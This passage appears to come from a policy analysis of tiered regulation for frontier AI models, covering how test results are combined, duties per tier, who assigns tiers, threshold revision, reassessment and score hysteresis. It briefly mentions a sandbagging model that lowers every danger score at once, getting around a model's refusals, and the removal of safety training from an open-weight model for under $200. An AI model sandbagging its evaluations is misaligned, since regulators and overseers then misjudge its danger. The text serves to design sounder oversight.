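Under an averaging rule, a developer can focus on whichever test is easiest to distort, whereas under the maximum rule it must distort every test that would put the model in the higher tier. The maximum rule adds little protection for a specialist such as Model B, which is in level 3 only because of its cyber score. Lowering that one score by 11 points would move the model to level 2. A regulator can make a specialist's tier harder to game by using several different cyber tests, any of which can place the model in level 3.

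Existing laws mostly use the weaker design. California's upper tier requires both high compute and high revenue, so a developer can avoid it by keeping either one low. The upper tiers of the July FRONTIER Act add a spending test, which gives developers a third way to avoid them. A sequence of tests that starts with compute is just as easy to avoid, because a developer only has to stay below the compute threshold. The European accounting rules that Bernard and colleagues studied fall in between, since a firm usually moves up when two of three measures (assets, sales and employees) pass their thresholds for two years running. Firms still gamed those rules, and a firm above exactly two thresholds needs to reduce only one measure to avoid moving up.

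A rule that any one measure can trigger still gives little protection if a single tactic can lower every measure. Splitting a European firm lowers its assets, sales and headcount together, though Bernard and colleagues found the tactic relatively uncommon because it is expensive. Weak elicitation or a sandbagging model can likewise lower every danger score at once, but neither changes the compute already used in training or the cloud provider's bill. Compute, spending and outside test results are therefore a stronger combination than three tests by the same developer, because different people hold the evidence for each. Letting any of them trigger duties causes more false alarms, so those duties should start with closer testing.

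Separate measures also let a regulator notice when one doesn't fit the others, as examiners did when Volkswagen's road and laboratory results disagreed. A model that writes excellent software but scores 15 in cyber deserves a second test by somebody else. So does a model that was trained with very high compute but scores poorly on every test. Model C fits that description although its developer is honest and was just unlucky, so the mismatch is a reason to test it again but not to put it in a higher tier.

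## Attaching requirements to a tier and revising it

Under the maximum rule, Model B's cyber score of 90 puts the whole model in tier 3. Its developer's duties then depend on whether tier 3 has one list of duties for every dangerous model, or whether each danger has its own tiers and its own list.

### One tier or several

A single tier is simpler to run. Developers, customers and inspectors have only one list of requirements to learn, and testers can stop once any score reaches the top level, because no other result could change the tier. But the list has to cover every danger that might put a model in tier 3. Model B's developer would have to build filters for questions about pathogens, and vet biologists who want fuller answers, even though the model scored only 20 in biology. The filters would block harmless questions from students without making anyone safer.

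With separate tiers, Model B's developer has strict cyber duties, a few autonomy duties and no others. The company policies that METR compared work roughly this way, with thresholds for particular dangers.

Separate tiers also reduce the effect of measurement errors. Under a single tier, a random error of 5 points puts Model A in tier 2 about half the time, which gives it level 2 duties in all four areas. The average number of areas in which it has duties it shouldn't have is therefore about two. Under separate tiers, each area has a 16% chance of error, so the average is about 0.6.

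Setting duties separately for each area takes more administration. Testers can't stop early, because a high score in cyber no longer settles the duties in biology. Each area also needs its own experts. Four areas with four possible results each (below level 1, or level 1, 2 or 3) give 256 combinations, but a regulator would have to write only 12 sets of duties, one for each level in each area.

The July 2026 FRONTIER Act is a single-tier scheme in this sense. It assigns developers to tiers by size, and the duties in each tier are the same whether a developer's models are dangerous in biology, in cyber or not at all. Its lead sponsor nevertheless calls it a "risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

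### Common duties and safeguards by area

It seems better to tie some duties to the overall tier and others to the level in each area than to tie them all to one or the other. Duties that apply to the whole model should follow the overall tier. These include protection against theft, because a thief gets all of the model's abilities, and permission to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove all its safeguards. Incident reports should also follow the overall tier, since an accident may not fit any listed area. Duties that concern one kind of request or user should follow the model's level in the relevant area.

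Model B's developer might then have these duties:

| What sets the duties | Model B's level | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tier | 3 | Strongest protection against theft, no open release, incident reports, outside audits |
| Cyber | 3 | Refuse attack requests from the public, vet users for advanced security work, monitor for attacks |
| Autonomy | 1 | Keep logs of long unattended runs |
| Biology | Below 1 | Retest after major changes |
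| AI research | Below 1 | Retest after major changes |

A model that scored 90 in biology and 20 in cyber would have the same common duties, strict biology safeguards and no cyber safeguards.

### More duties or fewer users

Tiers can become stricter by asking more of the developer or by letting fewer people use the model. The FRONTIER Act mostly does the first. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, developers in each tier must also meet every requirement of the tiers below, unless the Act expressly says otherwise. The text of the bill, from the U.S. House of Representatives, adds these duties at each step:

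| Tier | Duties added |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A published safety framework, an annual audit, registration, and a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

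When duties are cumulative, placing a developer in the wrong tier matters less. A developer placed one tier too high only does extra work, and one placed too low still does everything the lower tier requires. Developers also keep their existing duties when they grow into a higher tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, points out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident don't require any harm to have occurred, so even the bottom tier should give regulators some early warning.

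None of these duties keeps a dangerous model away from a criminal, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would do so by tightening the conditions of access. In tiers 2 and 3, where users generally have to register or pass vetting, the provider would also record what they do. In tier 3, the provider could cut off any organisation's access. Auditors and researchers who probe for weaknesses would have special access in both tiers.

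The two approaches catch different problems. An audit might find that Model B's developer guards its weights badly, which vetting customers would not reveal, while vetting would stop a known criminal from signing up. Developers pay for audits, but access limits burden every would-be user, most of whom mean no harm, and Toh and Jain accept that their plan would concentrate capability in fewer hands. For Model B, a regulator could reduce the burden on users by restricting only advanced cyber work and leaving the rest open to everyone. But if users can easily get around the model's refusals, the developer has to restrict the whole model.

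### Who decides the tier

A developer knows its model best and can assign a tier on the day the test results arrive. But companies apply different standards. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of Meta, whose framework requires safeguards only if a model has all the abilities that a threat scenario needs, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may act when a model has only some of them. One company could therefore require safeguards for a model while another requires none for a nearly identical one.

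A regulator can apply one standard to everybody, although Toh and Jain expect statutory thresholds to be slow and coarse. But it needs staff who can judge the evidence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another forum post, predicts that the bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft from December, would require the most from the government. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would instead rely on independent organisations.

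Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies too. They want national AI safety institutes to certify tiers and an international standards body to publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical rules. The July FRONTIER Act gives independent organisations a narrower job. They judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough, but they don't assign tiers. If they find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer the model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

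Developers will tend towards misses, since they pay for a high tier and bear only part of the harm from a low one. Officials probably lean towards false alarms, because the public will blame them more readily for a disaster than for delaying a useful product, though a government anxious to stay ahead of a rival country might lean towards misses. The leaning of independent assessors depends on their contract. Fees from the developer encourage misses, while the threat of losing their licence under the July FRONTIER Act encourages false alarms, for which the bill has no equivalent penalty.

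*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Tier assignment could work similarly. A regulator would write the levels and the combination rule, the developer would propose a tier, and an independent assessor would have a fixed number of days to confirm or raise it. If the two disagreed, the model would stay in the higher tier until the regulator decided. A developer could still launch a harmless model quickly, but it couldn't delay stricter requirements by disputing the tier.

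### Changing the thresholds

Whoever assigns the tiers will be working with thresholds that go out of date. The main laws and bills differ in who may change them:

| Text | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | When the Commission chooses |
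| SB 53 | The state legislature | Up or down | Reassessment every year |
| Federal bill, September 2025 | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | Up or down | When the Secretary proposes a change |

The FRONTIER Act requires the official to consider better algorithms, better hardware, training costs and inflation. The last three can justify a higher threshold, since inflation pushes small companies over a fixed revenue line and cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms can justify a lower threshold, because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If algorithms keep improving at their measured pace, then two years after Congress set the threshold, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model using about 1.6×10^25 FLOP. The official could see this happening but would have no power to lower the threshold in response.

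Letting the official only raise the thresholds makes misses more likely, but it protects developers from an official who wants to extend the law without asking Congress. That is a reasonable concern when the tier brings audits and heavy fines. A more sensible rule would let the official raise the money thresholds and move the compute threshold in either direction, at least for the duties to report and test. Any change under the bill takes effect at least 180 days after the official publishes the final version, so companies would have time to prepare.

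The EU's method is the most flexible because the Commission can amend the thresholds by delegated act. This is a rule that the Commission makes under powers granted by the law, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the thresholds. The Commission will create misses if it responds to complaints from industry, and it may create false alarms if it responds to a frightening incident.

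California must reassess its definitions every year, but they don't change until the legislature passes another law. The federal bill from September 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have required a joint resolution of Congress for each new definition. Both arrangements leave the old compute threshold in place whenever legislators are busy or divided. As algorithms improve, that threshold misses more models that need oversight, and as computing gets cheaper, it also covers more models that don't.

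The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That would address the cause of the drift, though the tests behind the definition would also become outdated. Some tests do so within months, so a two-year review suits revenue thresholds much better than test cut-offs.

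### When to assess a model again

A model's tier can become outdated even if the thresholds stay the same. If Model B's developer connects it to new tools that raise its autonomy score from 40 to 65, it moves from level 1 to level 2 in autonomy. It can also do more damage through cyberattacks, because they now need less human supervision. Its requirements wouldn't change under a single-tier scheme, since it is already in tier 3, but the mixed design would tighten the autonomy requirements.

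The July FRONTIER Act requires a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how it deploys a model. The bill's examples are new ways to fine-tune the model, new features and the release of its weights. But a change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is close to circular, because a developer that sees no need for an assessment can conclude that the change wasn't substantial. The bill gives the Commerce official 180 days to write clearer criteria.

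Those criteria should cover changes to the model, such as further training, as well as changes to its tools and users. The definition also leaves out discoveries about an unchanged model. If somebody finds a new way around Model B's refusals, or a better prompt that doubles its success rate, the old assessment is wrong even though the developer has changed nothing. An incident should prompt a reassessment for the same reason. To limit the work, the developer could run a short test in each area after every significant change and repeat the full assessment only when a score rises by more than the usual error.

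Published weights are the hardest case, because the model may change without anyone watching. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. No compute trigger for fine-tuning could sensibly be set that low. A draft statute by Ball would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. This makes clear who is responsible, but it is little use against someone who modifies a model anonymously. The original developer therefore has to assess the model before release, without safeguards and with the tools users are likely to add. If the result is too high for open release, the developer can still keep the weights private.

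### Moving down a tier

A model should move down a tier when better evidence shows that it is less dangerous than it seemed. Repeat tests might show that a high score was a fluke, or a laboratory trial might show that the model's good answers about viruses don't help novices grow them. A model can also move down because the world has become safer, for example if software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. A stronger rival is not a good reason to lower a model's tier, since the older model can still do everything it could before. Better refusals can justify wider access to a model but not weaker protection of its weights, because a thief could remove the refusals.

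The Center for American Progress reports that access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 loosened within two weeks of its limited launch. With a published rule for such decisions, a developer would know what evidence it needed.

Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act expire automatically. The Commerce Secretary can use them to suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and that the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew a final order. Automatic expiry raises the risk of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, since an order can lapse if officials act too slowly. But it seems a fair way to make the government keep justifying an order that stops a company from using its own product. Requirements to protect a model from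 theft burden users much less, so they should last until someone shows that the model no longer needs them.

Frontier developers cannot leave the Act's lowest tier this way, because the definition covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model. A developer stays in the tier permanently unless the official raises the compute threshold. The upper tiers are easier to leave. A company whose spending over 36 months is close to $1 billion could move in and out of the large tier from month to month, although the long period smooths out most of the variation.

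Test scores vary from one test to the next, so a model near a cut-off could change tiers often. If both its true score and the cut-off are 60, about half of its results will fall below the cut-off, and its tier will change after about every second test. The developer would keep hiring and dismissing security staff, and customers would keep gaining and losing access.

A lower threshold for leaving than for entering prevents most of this. Suppose models enter level 2 at 60 and leave only when they score below 50. With a random error of 5 points, a model in level 2 whose true score is 60 has a 2.3% chance of leaving at each test. Counting both exits and re-entries, it changes level about once in 23 tests.

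The gap between the scores for entering and leaving level 2 makes false alarms last longer. Under a single cut-off, random error would put Model A, whose true score is 55, in level 2 in any one area 16% of the time. With the gap, it has only a 16% chance of leaving at each test, so it spends half its time in level 2. The gap also gives developers a stronger motive to game the first test, because a high score is harder to undo.

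More accurate tests largely solve the problem. If each result is the average of four independent runs, the error falls to 2.5 points and the regulator can let models leave level 2 when they score below 55 instead of 50. The model at 60 changes level as rarely as before, but Model A now spends only about 4% of its time in level 2.
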